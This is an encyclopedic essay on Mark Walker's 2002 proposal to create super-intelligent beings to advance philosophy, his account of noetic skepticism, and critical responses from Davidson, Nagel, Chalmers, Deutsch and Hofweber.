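# Mark Walker's "Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy", skepticism and the simulation argument

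## Walker's proposal: create better philosophers

Mark Walker's *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy* appeared in March 2002 in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, an online journal with roots in transhumanism, the movement that favors using technology to take people past their biological limits. Walker, a Canadian-American philosopher who later became a professor at New Mexico State University, was then a research associate at Trinity College in the University of Toronto. He was also the journal's editor-in-chief, and he announced the paper himself on 23 March in a short message under the heading *New Volume of the Journal of Evolution and Technology*. (He thanks two anonymous referees in the acknowledgements.)

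Walker proposes that if philosophical questions are too hard for human beings, people might try to create more intelligent beings to work on them. His paper is about higher intelligence and the limits of human thought. It does not discuss simulated worlds or reply to Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, according to which either almost no civilizations ever run detailed simulations of their ancestors or we are almost certainly living in one. The paper and the simulation argument are comparable only because both start from an idea about future technology and end in doubt about what humans know.

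Walker had been working on the idea for most of a decade. His doctoral thesis at the Australian National University, *Becoming Gods* (Walker 1994), gave it as a short deductive argument. The first premise is that humans will complete philosophy only if philosophers become as godlike as possible. The second is that philosophers will not become as godlike as possible unless humans attempt to create a new species of philosophers. It follows that humans will complete philosophy only if they make that attempt. Walker credits the link between philosophy and godlikeness to Hegel, who thought that humanity had become godlike through its own history. Walker rejects that view of history because of Darwin, since natural selection has no goal and nothing guarantees that it produced a species capable of the complete truth.

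Much of the argument depends on the words "as godlike as possible". If a more intelligent species could exist at all, then philosophers who stay human are not as godlike as possible, and G → A is almost trivially true. But F → G is then a very strong claim, since it means that no being less godlike than the maximum, human or otherwise, could complete the task. Walker had been working on the proposal for seven years when he presented an early version of the paper to the Canadian Philosophical Association in Quebec City in May 2001. In the published version he makes a more modest conjecture, that philosophy *might* make more progress if people tried to create beings more intelligent than humans.

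### The gap and four responses to it

Walker starts from a mismatch between what philosophers want and the kind of animal they are. Philosophers from Plato to Hegel wanted a complete account of reality, which he variously calls the unity of thought and Being, absolute knowledge, and a final theory of everything. That ambition might look reasonable if a god had made human souls out of divine material, but it looks much less reasonable for a species that traces its ancestry to slime (his word).

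Some philosophers deny that there is any gap. Hegel did, claiming that humanity had reached absolute knowledge. Walker also counts the American philosopher Donald Davidson among them, because Davidson argued that all languages can be translated into one another, which seems to rule out truths that only some alien way of thinking could express.

Deflationists admit the gap and give philosophy an easier task, such as working out how things "hang together", in Wilfrid Sellars's phrase. Walker's examples are William James, Richard Rorty and Hilary Putnam, along with pragmatists and naturalists more generally. James, who was frank about the gap, thought that humans stand to the universe roughly as the cats and dogs in a library stand to the human life around them.

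Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), admits the gap between philosophy's aims and what philosophers can achieve, but refuses to lower the aims. He thinks philosophers should keep looking for "eternal and nonlocal truth" even though they know they will not get it, and that a culture that tries to skip philosophy will never grow up. Walker calls this attitude stoic resolve.

His own answer, inflationism, rests on the observation that one can close a gap between an aim and an ability from either side. Deflationists bring the aim down. One could instead bring the ability up, by creating philosophers better suited to the aim. We need not abandon philosophy, in other words; "philosophy ought to abandon us". (Somebody suggested to him that "amplificatory" would sound less unfortunate. He agreed with the sentiment and kept "inflationism" for the contrast.)

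### The argument for inflationism

The philosophers of the future would be what Walker calls super-intelligent beings, or SIBs. A SIB is any creature whose intelligence exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds that of apes. It could be an enhanced human, a selectively bred human or a future supercomputer. The definition is inexact because, as Walker concedes, nobody has a scale for comparing intelligence across species. We can rank a Great Dane below an orangutan and an orangutan below a human, but we can't say by how much.

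He does not number his premises in 2002. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The traditional aim of philosophy is a complete and true account of reality.
2. Human intelligence came about through natural selection, which does not aim at minds capable of such an account. Humans may well be unequal to it.
3. Intelligence is not fixed, and technology may soon allow people to create SIBs.
4. SIBs would be able to think about aspects of the universe that humans cannot think about, just as humans can think about things that chimpanzees cannot.
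5. So SIBs would have a better chance than humans of reaching the aim, and human inability is not in itself a reason to give the aim up.

The conclusion is deliberately weak, since a better chance than ours could still be very small. The claim about what SIBs could think extrapolates from a single comparison, between apes and humans, and assumes that the next step up would be of the same kind. The claim about technology is empirical and could turn out to be false. Walker accepts that if creating higher intelligences proves impossible, inflationism fails, because a deflationist would dismiss the completion of philosophy in some other possible world.

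Walker tries to show that two of his rivals are closer to him than they might think. Putnam calls for a "moratorium" on ontology (the study of what there is) and epistemology (the theory of knowledge), at least in their grand traditional forms. He thinks the attempt at a total explanation, one that would include the thinker who discovers it, has failed because it "goes beyond the bounds of any explanation that we have". But a moratorium is temporary, and Putnam adds that nobody today can guess what another millennium, or another Renaissance, may bring. Walker argues that if a change in culture might reopen the grand questions, so might a change in biology as large as the one that separates humans from australopithecines, their small-brained early relatives. He concludes that deflationists are "flat-out wrong" to say that nobody can pursue the old ambition of a total explanation.

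That is too quick. In the same passage, Putnam says that he does *not* regard the urge to know everything as optional, or as the product of a false presupposition. Other deflationists, such as Rorty, do think something like this, but their complaint is not about philosophers' ability. If it is a mistake to want a perfect mirror of nature, cleverer philosophers would only be better equipped to pursue a mistaken goal. Walker has a partial answer in the thesis, where he wants the "gods" to decide between the competing conceptions of philosophy as well as to practice it. They might conclude that Rorty was right. That is a fair reply, but it means that inflationism keeps the question open without refuting the people who think it is a bad question.

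Walker's use of Nagel is neater, and he had already made it in 1994. Nagel confesses that the problems in his book seem to need "an order of intelligence wholly different from mine". Walker replies that the obvious move is to create one. He takes Nagel's remark to be about the human species, though Nagel wrote "mine" and the line could be read as modesty about himself. Walker's reading is defensible, since Nagel also argues that the world extends beyond the reach of human minds. But Nagel carried on partly because he thought philosophizing was good for the people who do it, and they can't pass that benefit on to a successor.

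### What Walker leaves open

Walker recommends very little. He puts the practical choice among the four positions outside the scope of the paper, and he declines to answer the charge that creating SIBs would be wrong. He also doesn't supply the ethical premise needed to get from "humans must attempt this if they are to complete philosophy" to "humans ought to attempt this". He is not always so careful, and at one point he tells those who count themselves footnotes to Plato that "it is clear where our duty lies". But his cautious official position gives him a reply to deflationists who object on ethical grounds. They have moved from "we cannot" to "we should not", which would be a new argument for deflationism.

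Walker sees danger whether or not people create SIBs. Creating them risks human extinction, since our "transcendent children" might turn on us. If people decide against it, somebody has to enforce the decision everywhere. Walker thinks this would be harder than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, because those require a large industrial base, while any number of laboratories could do the genetic work. Computers are no easier to police. Suppose that a machine needs 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) to match a human mind, and that the law caps computers at a tenth of that. Ten graduate students could still link ten legal computers together. Walker does not think the technology is unstoppable, but he fears that stopping it could take a regime that would make Orwell's *1984* look like anarchy. The paper ends by calling on philosophers to take up these questions, which they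 had left mostly to engineers, scientists and science-fiction writers.

### Whose aim would a SIB fulfill?

If the SIBs finish philosophy with a theory as far beyond human readers as the *Critique of Pure Reason* is beyond a chimpanzee, would anybody have what Plato and Hegel wanted? For some aims, it doesn't matter who achieves them. A mason, for example, may be content that others will finish the cathedral after his death. Wanting to understand something is not obviously like this, and if the goal is to unite thought with Being, it matters whose thought it is.

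Whether humans could accept the SIBs' answers on authority depends on the kind of question. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, suggests in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014) putting the big questions as choices among a small number of options. Humans could then learn from the SIBs, say, that free will is compatible with determinism, without being able to follow the reasons. Chalmers thinks that truth is the primary aim of at least much of philosophy, and he allows that a community may perhaps know something collectively when it defers to the few members who know it. So a second-hand answer would be worth having. But Walker is mainly interested in truths that humans may be unable even to formulate, and deference doesn't help with those because humans would have nothing to accept.

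Walker does not discuss the objection. Torres (2014), in *Transhumanism and Philosophy*, an essay in favor of inflationism, avoids it by putting "we" in quotation marks and counting our posthuman descendants among us. This changes the aim more than it answers the objection. Walker's own material contains a better reply. He mentions adding neurons grown from stem cells to a living brain, and he writes that the traditional aim requires us to "radically improve ourselves". If the person who asked the question gets the better brain, she may come to understand the answer herself. The objection then applies to building successors but not to upgrading people who already exist, at least if they are still the same people afterwards.

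### Is intelligence what philosophy lacks?

As evidence of the lack of agreement among philosophers, Chalmers cites a 2009 survey sent to about 2,000 professional philosophers, of whom some 47% replied. On 23 of its 30 questions, no view had the support of 60% of respondents. Only the view that there is an external world, and that skeptics about it are wrong, passed 80%. Mathematicians have done better. By Chalmers's count, they had clearly solved around ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set in 1900 and partly solved seven, while none of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) had led to universal agreement.

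The reason for this is much less clear. Chalmers's immediate explanation is that philosophical arguments nearly always include a premise that an opponent can deny without giving up much. He also considers seven deeper explanations, each of which he thinks may be partly right. More intelligence would help with only some of them. If there are no objective truths in some area (ethics, perhaps), SIBs will not find any. If philosophers disagree because the profession rewards disagreement, or because their theses are so far removed from any data, more intelligence is not the obvious remedy. Some disputes are verbal, and patience might resolve them just as well. Part of the trouble may also lie in how questions are counted, since those that become answerable are reclassified as physics or psychology.

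The remaining explanations, which Walker's proposal depends on, are psychological and evolutionary: human minds are badly suited to philosophical questions. Chalmers doubts the evolutionary one because natural selection did not prepare humans for abstract mathematics or highly theoretical science either, and they seem to manage those. So a species' origins are a poor guide to what it can work out, and Walker's appeal to evolution shows that humans might not be up to philosophy but gives little reason to think this is likely.

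Chalmers also observes that the ablest philosophers disagree about the big questions roughly as much as other philosophers do. If limited intelligence were what prevented agreement, one might expect the ablest to converge at least a little. The observation is informal, and Walker could answer that the whole range of human intelligence is tiny compared with the gap between apes and humans, and that the cleverest chimpanzee is no closer to quantum physics than the dullest.

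Colin McGinn and Peter van Inwagen share Walker's diagnosis. Van Inwagen argues that some level of intelligence would suffice for the big questions. Humans are not far above it, or they would have made more progress by now, and it would be a coincidence if they were exactly at it, so they are probably below it. Chalmers replies that this coincidence has already happened elsewhere, because humans seem to be only just clever enough for an enormous range of scientific and mathematical questions. He leaves the matter undecided. If McGinn and van Inwagen are right, he adds, people might still get their answers by enhancing themselves, or by building more intelligent machines, which could then build better ones. Chalmers thus treats inflationism as a fallback, and his working assumption in the meantime is that humans can answer the questions and should keep trying.

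Inflationism also requires that some being be able to find the answers. Chalmers has argued that a being who knew all the fundamental facts about the natural world and reasoned ideally could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. If he is wrong, even perfect reasoners might never agree, and a society of SIBs would just have more sophisticated disagreements than ours.

Not everyone regards disagreement as a fault. Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, treats convergence as a defect instead. Barbara Ellen Hannan, who reviewed Blackford and Broderick's *Philosophy's Future* (2017) for The Philosophers' Magazine, agrees with Russell that the questions are worth studying for their own sake, and thinks they probably mark the limits of what humans can understand. She shares Walker's premise but reaches something like Nagel's conclusion. Such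 views weaken Walker's case less than one might expect, because in 2002 he argues from human origins and hardly from disagreement.

### Reception and a later restatement

Few writers have discussed the 2002 paper directly. Torres names and endorses it in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, on whose board Walker has served. Torres considers minds with concepts that humans lack, and adds a second possibility, minds that have no new kinds of thought but remember everything humanity has learned and work very fast. Torres thinks even these would help, since no single person can now hold enough of human knowledge to see how it fits together. Torres returned to the theme in "The Future of Philosophy is CYBORG", in issue 141 of Philosophy Now.

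The general idea has spread further than Walker's paper. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* makes a case that AI systems could come closer than humans to the right answers on moral questions. One reason it gives for optimism is that philosophy is a priori, so it requires no contact with the physical world and could go quickly. Chalmers lists distance from data as one possible reason philosophers get stuck, so the same feature can look like an advantage or a handicap.

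Walker returned to the topic in "Between Gods and Apes: On the Lack of Scientific and Philosophical Progress", his chapter in Blackford and Broderick's collection. The title echoes a fragment of Heraclitus, quoted in both of his earlier works, in which the wisest man looks like an ape beside a god. As Blackford summarizes the chapter, Walker now doubts that even science makes the progress it appears to make. Given how limited human cognitive capacities are, much of that appearance may be wishful thinking, and philosophers are at least a little humbler about it. If so, science and philosophy differ less than the usual comparison assumes, and the problem to explain is a limit on human minds in general. This agrees with the 2002 paper, where the final theory that humans may be unable to reach is scientific as well as philosophical. It agrees less well with Walker's reliance on biology and computer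 science to show that SIBs are feasible. Hannan's reading of the chapter reduces this tension. She takes the doubt to concern *final* truth about empirical matters, and someone can give up hope of reaching that while still trusting geneticists to make a larger brain.

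## Noetic skepticism: truths that humans may be unable to conceive

Inflationism depends on there being truths that a better mind could reach but humans cannot. Noetic skepticism is Walker's term for the doubt that humans can even form the thoughts required. He uses an example from cosmology to contrast it with the more familiar justificatory skepticism.

Suppose scientists take only two hypotheses about the universe seriously. H1 is the big bang model, and H2 is the steady-state model, on which the universe has always been more or less as it is now. The evidence favors H1. A justificatory skeptic replies that H2 could still be true, because an evil demon might have planted the background radiation that seems to be left over from the big bang. This skeptic understands both hypotheses and doubts only that anyone can know which is right. A noetic skeptic suggests that both may be false and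 that the truth is H3, a theory too complex for any human to conceive.

H3 posits a billion billion billion billion billion billion initial conditions, or (10⁹)⁶ = 10⁵⁴, and each takes at least 10⁵⁴ bits to describe. The whole theory therefore needs at least 10⁵⁴ × 10⁵⁴ = 10¹⁰⁸ bits. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so writing H3 down would require storing about 10²⁸ bits in every atom.

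### Inconceivable, or only too long?

H3 is an odd example of the inconceivable, since Walker describes it in one sentence, though nobody can state it in full. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, distinguishes two kinds of ineffable fact. No human will ever think or say the complete list of distances between the earth's grains of sand, of which there are about 10²⁴. But each distance is easy to state, and someone with enough time and memory could get through the list. Hofweber calls such a fact de facto ineffable. A completely ineffable fact is one that humans could not represent even with unlimited time and memory.

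Like the sand example, H3 as Walker describes it doesn't require a concept that humans lack. It is still a reason for doubt, because a theory that is too long is as unknown to us as one that is too strange. But it doesn't support inflationism, because Walker needs truths that are too hard for us but manageable for SIBs, and H3 is too hard for both. A being with a brain twice the size of ours could not hold 10¹⁰⁸ bits, and neither could a computer that stored one bit in every atom in the observable universe.

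### Four conditions, four skepticisms

Walker (2002), in *On The Fourfold Root Of Philosophical Skepticism*, a companion paper published that October, treats noetic skepticism as one of four related forms of skepticism. He starts with the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which Edmund Gettier showed to be incomplete. Suppose Fred has worked for forty years in an office with a reliable clock. One morning he sees that it shows nine, and it is nine, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Fred has a justified true belief, but most people would say that he doesn't know the time. Walker uses "gettier" to name the missing condition, which has to rule out this kind of luck, and leaves it to others to explain what it is.

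Knowledge then has four necessary conditions, and a skeptic can attack any of them:

- Belief: noetic skepticism doubts that humans can form the relevant beliefs at all.
- Truth: aletheia skepticism (from the Greek for truth) doubts that humans can get hold of the truth.
- Justification: justificatory skepticism doubts that the evidence is good enough.
- Gettier: gettier skepticism doubts that our beliefs, even if they are true and justified, are more than lucky.

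To illustrate the last of these, Walker imagines two demon brothers, one controlling thought and the other the world. Working independently, one makes everybody believe that the Moon is feta and Mars is cheddar, while the other makes this true. Everyone's beliefs about the solar system are then correct, but only by coincidence, so nobody has knowledge of it.

Walker argues that the usual way of supporting justificatory skepticism supports the other three kinds equally well, though he does not argue that any of them is correct. This method relies on defeaters, possibilities that a person must rule out before a claim counts as knowledge. For example, Barry says that Dawn is at the bar, then hears that Dawn, who is strongly opposed to drinking, has an identical twin who is not. If Barry can't rule out that he saw the twin, he doesn't know that Dawn is there. Descartes' evil demon is a defeater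 of the same form, but it threatens nearly everything that people believe about the external world. The brain in a vat is a modern version of the demon.

A noetic skeptic asks why we should consider only the defeaters that humans can imagine. A monkey can't conceive of being a brain in a vat, and there may be possibilities that we are equally unable to conceive. No human could rule out Walker's most troubling suggestion, a demon who has tampered with human reason so that we can't grasp exactly those concepts that describe the real world.

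How much this argument achieves depends on one's prior view of defeaters. Contextualists hold, roughly, that everyday standards for knowledge don't require Barry to rule out demons, and they can say the same about possibilities that nobody can conceive. Walker also admits that some readers may take his argument as a reductio of the whole strategy. And noetic skepticism adds little for anyone who already accepts that the possibility of a demon undermines our knowledge of the external world. The more interesting claim is that there may be truths humans will never reach, whatever else they know.

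### The child and the map

Walker supports that claim with two analogies. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifteen-year-old can understand 80% of what an average adult knows and a two-year-old 20%. If humans are to an omniscient being as the fifteen-year-old is to the adult, they miss a fifth of what it knows. If they are more like the two-year-old, they miss four-fifths, and Walker thinks the skepticism is then global. But the two-year-old still knows where her cup is, so the analogy is a reason for modesty about how much we know, not for doubt about any particular thing we know.

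The other analogy, which Walker uses to explain an idea of Kant's, is more threatening. It compares human concepts to a flat map, which can't show that the shortest way from Canada to China is through the earth, and which often makes Greenland far too big. Our concepts may likewise leave out parts of reality and distort what they do represent. Evolution could have given us these maplike concepts because they were useful, while more accurate ones, like a globe, would have taken up brainpower for little gain in survival.

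Part of the map analogy belongs under aletheia skepticism, by Walker's own definitions. To explain noetic skepticism, he compares humans to a monkey, which has no false views about physics because it has no views about physics at all. Someone who has concluded from a map that Greenland is as big as Africa does have a view, and it is false. Map users can also correct for the distortion if they know which projection the mapmaker used, but Walker has to assume that humans have no such rule for their own concepts.

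Walker gets more support from philosophers and scientists who think of the mind as a biological organ. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that if our innate make-up constrains which concepts we can acquire, there will be thoughts we are not equipped to think. He pointed out that people accept this about every other species, and that nobody would be impressed by an a priori proof that spiders can grasp the true science. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that few true theories may be accessible to humans, and that it may be a "lucky accident" that any are. Colin McGinn explains philosophy's lack of progress by cognitive limits, though Hofweber finds it unclear whether McGinn means limits on what humans can represent or on what they can understand.

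### Davidson's argument from translation

Donald Davidson tried to show that no such limit makes sense. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacks the idea that different groups might see the world through different sets of concepts. His main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Two groups have different conceptual schemes only if translation between their languages fails.
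2. An alien scheme would therefore have to be largely true but untranslatable.
3. We have no grasp of truth apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to entail, for every sentence *s*, a theorem of the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *p* is *s* itself or its translation into the language of the theory.
4. So we don't understand what "true but untranslatable" would mean.

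This concerns complete failures of translation. For partial failures, Davidson looks at how people interpret one another. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch and admires the "yawl", you will probably conclude that he uses the word differently from you, not that he has misjudged the position of a mast. To interpret anyone, you have to assume that they are right about most things. After that, nothing forces you to attribute the remaining differences to their concepts rather than their beliefs.

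The third step is the weakest. Tarski's requirement is a test for theories of truth that we can state. It does not by itself imply that something can be true only if we could translate it.

Walker attacks elsewhere. He points out that translation could succeed in one direction and fail in the other, which gives four cases:

| Case | Our language into theirs | Their language into ours |
|---|---|---|
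| 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 2 | succeeds | fails |
| 3 | fails | succeeds |
| 4 | fails | fails |

Case 3 describes an adult listening to a five-year-old, and case 2 is how Walker pictures humans listening to SIBs. According to Walker, Davidson considers only cases 1 and 4 and dismisses the others in a parenthesis ("I shall neglect possible asymmetries") without explaining why.

The parenthesis is there, but the gap is smaller than Walker makes it out to be. Davidson counts it as partial failure when some range of sentences can be translated and some range cannot. If SIBs can translate everything we say, then the part of their language that translates our sentences has equivalents in ours, and the rest has none. Case 2 is therefore a partial failure from our side, and Davidson discusses partial failures.

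Davidson concludes that "we could not be in a position to judge" that others had radically different concepts. In case 2, however, the SIBs are in that position. They could translate all of our sentences, notice which of their own had no equivalent, as adults do with children, and tell us about it. Davidson discusses a similar story, in which a speaker of Saturnian translates Plutonian, a language that nobody can put into English. He asks how we would know that we had understood the Saturnian correctly. This is a good question if our translations of Saturnian are shaky, but a much weaker one if the SIBs speak fluent English. Davidson also accepts that translation can fail locally, and that one language may have predicates with no equivalent in another. He could perhaps allow that SIBs would have truths we can't express, and deny only that this amounts to a different scheme. Walker's conclusion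 is still tenable, but mostly because Davidson's argument doesn't rule it out.

### Nine-year-olds and chess players

Walker's example of the five-year-old is awkward because she will grow up and add words to the language she already speaks. Nagel's version, which Walker cites as similar to his own, avoids this problem by imagining people with a permanent mental age of nine, who will never grasp some things the rest of us can. Nagel suggests that other beings might likewise grasp things we never will.

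Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, objects that this only explains why the idea is intuitive. Davidson offers a reason, based on Tarski, for departing from intuition, and Nagel never discusses it. The objection seems right. The example of the nine-year-olds clarifies what Walker means but doesn't refute Davidson.

Edward's own example does more for noetic skepticism. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players tell her that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. They explain how, using only concepts that she has, such as a king and a move, and demonstrate on the board, but she can't follow it. Suppose that she never will. Then a truth can be fully expressible in a person's language and still be beyond that person's understanding. Davidson could be right that every truth translates into English, and there might still be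 truths that no English speaker could understand. (The child can at least take the players' word that there was a forced mate. It is the explanation that she can't have.)

### From monkey calls to hyperlanguages

Walker also has a fallback in case Davidson is right that all languages are intertranslatable. Chimpanzees would then have no language, since they can't translate quantum physics, but animals without language still pass on information. East African vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Other vervets run into trees at the leopard call, look up or run into bushes at the eagle call, and stand on their hind legs to search the grass at the snake call. Walker calls such a system a protolanguage. SIBs might have a hyperlanguage, which would stand to human language as human language stands to the calls, and Davidson's argument would not apply to it. In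 a note, Walker imagines explaining the argument to creatures with brains the size of a football stadium, who reply in English that we may define "language" that way if we like, but that they use something else among themselves.

This makes Davidson's thesis sound like a matter of definition, which he was trying to avoid. He writes that translatability should be the conclusion of an argument, not a stipulation, and his reasons concern truth and belief. Those reasons apply to the stadium brains whatever we call their signals. If what these creatures tell one another is correct, it seems it should also count as true.

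Walker answers that they might deal in "Hypertruth". In the *Prolegomena* he uses "aletheia skepticism" for the idea that wisdom might require a standard higher than truth. In the companion paper, seven months later, the same term means that truth is mostly out of our reach. These are different doubts, since on the earlier one humans could have plenty of truth and still fall short of wisdom. Hypertruth is an obscure idea, but Walker is not alone in thinking that "truth" may be the wrong word for what humans lack. Filcheva (2017), in *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations*, argues that philosophers should not describe ineffable aspects of reality in terms of ineffable truths.

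The vervet example doesn't really add a new argument either. Zoologists can say in English what each call conveys, but English can't be translated into the calls. This is case 3, and a hyperlanguage would just be case 2 again. It is also unclear whether a hyperlanguage could surpass human language as human language surpasses vervet calls. Vervets have a small stock of calls, whereas humans can build any number of sentences from a limited vocabulary and coin new words when they need them.

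Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, emphasizes this last ability. If angels use the word "flurg" for something that no human language has a term for, we can introduce our own word and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. The philosopher Matti Eklund had objected that such a word would not represent the thing the way the angels' word does, because it would not show the thing's structure. Richardson replies that we could also stipulate a structure-preserving mapping between their expressions and ours. He concludes that human languages can represent anything that any language can, but that understanding an alien language in the ordinary, direct way may take cognitive resources we don't have. This is close to Edward's result. A person could name the SIBs' final theory "T" and truly say that T is correct without having learned any of it.

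### Deutsch's universal explainers

The comparisons with apes, monkeys and children all assume that other minds could surpass ours as ours surpass theirs. The physicist David Deutsch denies this. In a podcast interview, Patel's *David Deutsch*, he argues that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any being can. The human brain, he says, is Turing-complete, meaning that it can in principle run any program that any computer can run. Its only hardware limits are speed and memory, and people can add to both. If extraterrestrials had a special organ for grasping some concept, that organ would be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could do the same job for us. Deutsch thinks that apes lack the right program, and guesses that one could even install a human mind in an ape's brain.

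If Deutsch is right, humans have crossed a threshold that apes have not, and SIBs have no further threshold to cross. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides instead with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who thinks that parts of reality may be as far beyond our brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The article relies on the appeal to evolution that Chalmers doubted. That appeal doesn't rebut Deutsch's view, since a brain could have become universal whatever it evolved for.

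Computer science has something like Walker's ladder of minds. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a series of classes of machines, from finite-state machines up to Turing machines, in which each class can recognize some formal languages that the class below it cannot. Turing machines are the highest class, unless more powerful machines turn out to be possible. Deutsch places humans in this highest class. The paper cites work that places human computation, in practice, in a much more restricted class, though Deutsch could attribute the difference to speed and memory.

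A better objection is that running a program is not the same as understanding something. In an online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one commenter says that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably compute a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, but that this has little to do with understanding the result. Edward's chess-watching child is in a similar position. A universal machine also needs to have a program before it can run it. Even if understanding the final theory just means running the right program, Deutsch's argument does not guarantee that humans would ever find that program.

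Deutsch also concedes more than he seems to. He thinks that humans can understand anything once they have added enough speed and memory, but a human with a sufficiently augmented brain is one of Walker's SIBs. In Hofweber's terms, Deutsch denies that anything is completely ineffable but allows that many things may be ineffable in practice. His objection therefore defeats the ape analogy if Walker means a barrier that no extra speed or memory could remove, but the two agree if Walker means only that humans would need much better brains.

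### Describing what nobody can conceive

Nobody can give an example of a truth that humans cannot conceive, because giving the example would mean conceiving it. Walker regards this as a potentially decisive objection and answers it with an example from the history of geometry. In the eighteenth century it seemed reasonable to claim to know that Euclid's geometry described the world. A skeptic could have replied that there might be other geometries that nobody could conceive in detail. She could not have described them, but later mathematics and physics proved her right.

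The example shows that a vague doubt can be a good one. It doesn't show that anything is beyond human conception, since humans worked out non-Euclidean geometry within a few decades, without any improvement to their brains. The eighteenth-century skeptic was right that there were alternatives nobody had conceived, but she would have been wrong to say that nobody ever would.

Hofweber answers more directly that there is no contradiction in saying true things about a fact one cannot state, including that one cannot state it. On Oxford University Press's blog (2017), he writes that it is easy to name facts that are ineffable for other creatures, even though nobody can name one that is ineffable for humans. A squirrel, for instance, can't represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and other beings might see us as similarly limited.

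Why, then, do people never seem to run into these facts? The Blog of the APA's *Ineffable Facts, Deep Ignorance, and the Sub-Algebra Hypothesis, Part 2* (2017) sets out a possible explanation. Anyone who adds, subtracts and multiplies whole numbers always gets whole numbers, and so never comes across a fraction. The facts that humans can represent may be closed in a similar way: if we can represent an event we can also represent its cause, and if we can represent a fact we can also represent its explanation. Ordinary inquiry would then never lead us to the edge. Hofweber (2018), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, infers that we should be humble about metaphysics but not about ordinary inquiry. (He is not sure that there are any ineffable facts. The arguments for them rest on an assumption that he thinks is probably false.)

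If this is how human thought is limited, H3 is misleading as well as too long. Walker presents it as a rival to the big bang, so if it is true, our best cosmology is false. On Hofweber's hypothesis, the facts we cannot represent would not affect cosmology as long as it covers only the causes and explanations of things we can represent. But they would matter to someone who wanted an account of reality as a whole, which Walker wants philosophy to provide.

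## Can skepticism be tested by building higher intelligences?

If nobody can give an example of a truth that humans cannot conceive, it is hard to see how anyone could find out whether there are any. Walker suggests building a cleverer thinker and seeing what it comes up with. He states the idea as two hypotheses about a primate that he names *Homo bigheadus*:

1. A primate with a brain of 2,200 cubic centimeters (cc) will exceed humans in intelligence by the same margin as humans exceed chimpanzees.
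2. Such a primate will be able to gather information and think about aspects of the universe that exceed human ability by the same margin again.

The second hypothesis is the one that bears on skepticism. Noetic skepticism, as Walker defines it, holds only that some truths may lie beyond human thought. He contrasts his view with that of Nagel, who at times seems to hold that some do. If somebody built *Homo bigheadus* and it had true thoughts that no human could ever follow, it would be a fact about human biology that some truths are beyond us.

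Stephen Hawking argued in a 1980 lecture that physicists might have a complete theory of physical interactions by the end of the century. Walker finds it hard to see how physicists could be so confident before anybody has done the experiment. This is a demanding standard, because if physicists had to wait for a 2,200 cc brain, they would presumably have to wait for the next larger one too, and Walker already imagines *Homo bigheadus* creating a *Homo biggerheadus* with 4,000 cc.

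### Why 2,200?

Walker doesn't explain the figure, but he may have derived it from his other estimates. He estimates that an ape with a human-sized body would have a brain of about 400 cc. Human brains are about 1,300 cc, which is 900 cc larger, and the brain of *Homo bigheadus* would be larger than ours by the same amount.

This works only if intelligence depends on the number of cubic centimeters added. If the ratio of brain sizes matters instead, the new primate falls well short. Our brains are 3.25 times the size of the scaled-up ape's, while *Homo bigheadus* would have only 1.7 times our volume, a smaller advantage than we have over australopithecines. To match our ratio, it would need about 4,200 cc, roughly the brain size of *Homo biggerheadus*. Walker himself wavers on this. A page after stating the hypothesis, he guesses that the gap would be like the one between humans and australopithecines,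 a weaker claim than the one about chimpanzees.

Walker also concedes that brain volume may be the wrong thing to measure. Whales have bigger brains than humans, and dolphins have a higher ratio of brain to body weight, the measure he uses. Intelligence might depend instead on the neocortex, or on how far the two hemispheres specialize. One research group might therefore double the neocortex while another enlarged the whole brain by half, and Walker accepts that there is no "the crucial genetic engineering test".

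### The paper in *Theoria*

Walker treats the question more fully in "Skepticism and Naturalism: Can Philosophical Skepticism Be Scientifically Tested?", in *Theoria* 70 (1), pages 62 to 97. *Naturalizing skepticism* (Jiménez-Rolland 2024) dates the article to 2004, which fits the volume number. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, gives 2008, which is probably when the publisher put the article online. The *Prolegomena* cites a manuscript version from 2000.

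Naturalists think that philosophy should be continuous with science, and they tend to dismiss evil-demon arguments as not their concern. Jiménez-Rolland argues that skeptics can still challenge them by meeting scientific standards, and he uses Walker's paper as an example. Walker begins with well-confirmed biology and cognitive science, including the claim that organisms have built-in limits on the concepts they can form. He proposes experiments to find out whether humans have such limits. If the experiments showed that humans cannot formulate a final theory of everything, the result would be a *local* skepticism, on which our knowledge can never be complete. If one field after another proved to be beyond human understanding, Walker thinks the local skepticism would "mutate into a full-blown global skepticism".

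That last step doesn't follow, because no matter how many subjects are closed to us, our beliefs about the others may still be true. Global skepticism would also apply to the biology the experiment relied on. Jiménez-Rolland answers this second problem by treating the argument as a reductio, in which the skeptic assumes that science gives us knowledge and shows, by scientific means, that it doesn't. That is a legitimate way to argue, but the experiments would then have to show that human theories are false, and Walker describes only evidence that they are incomplete.

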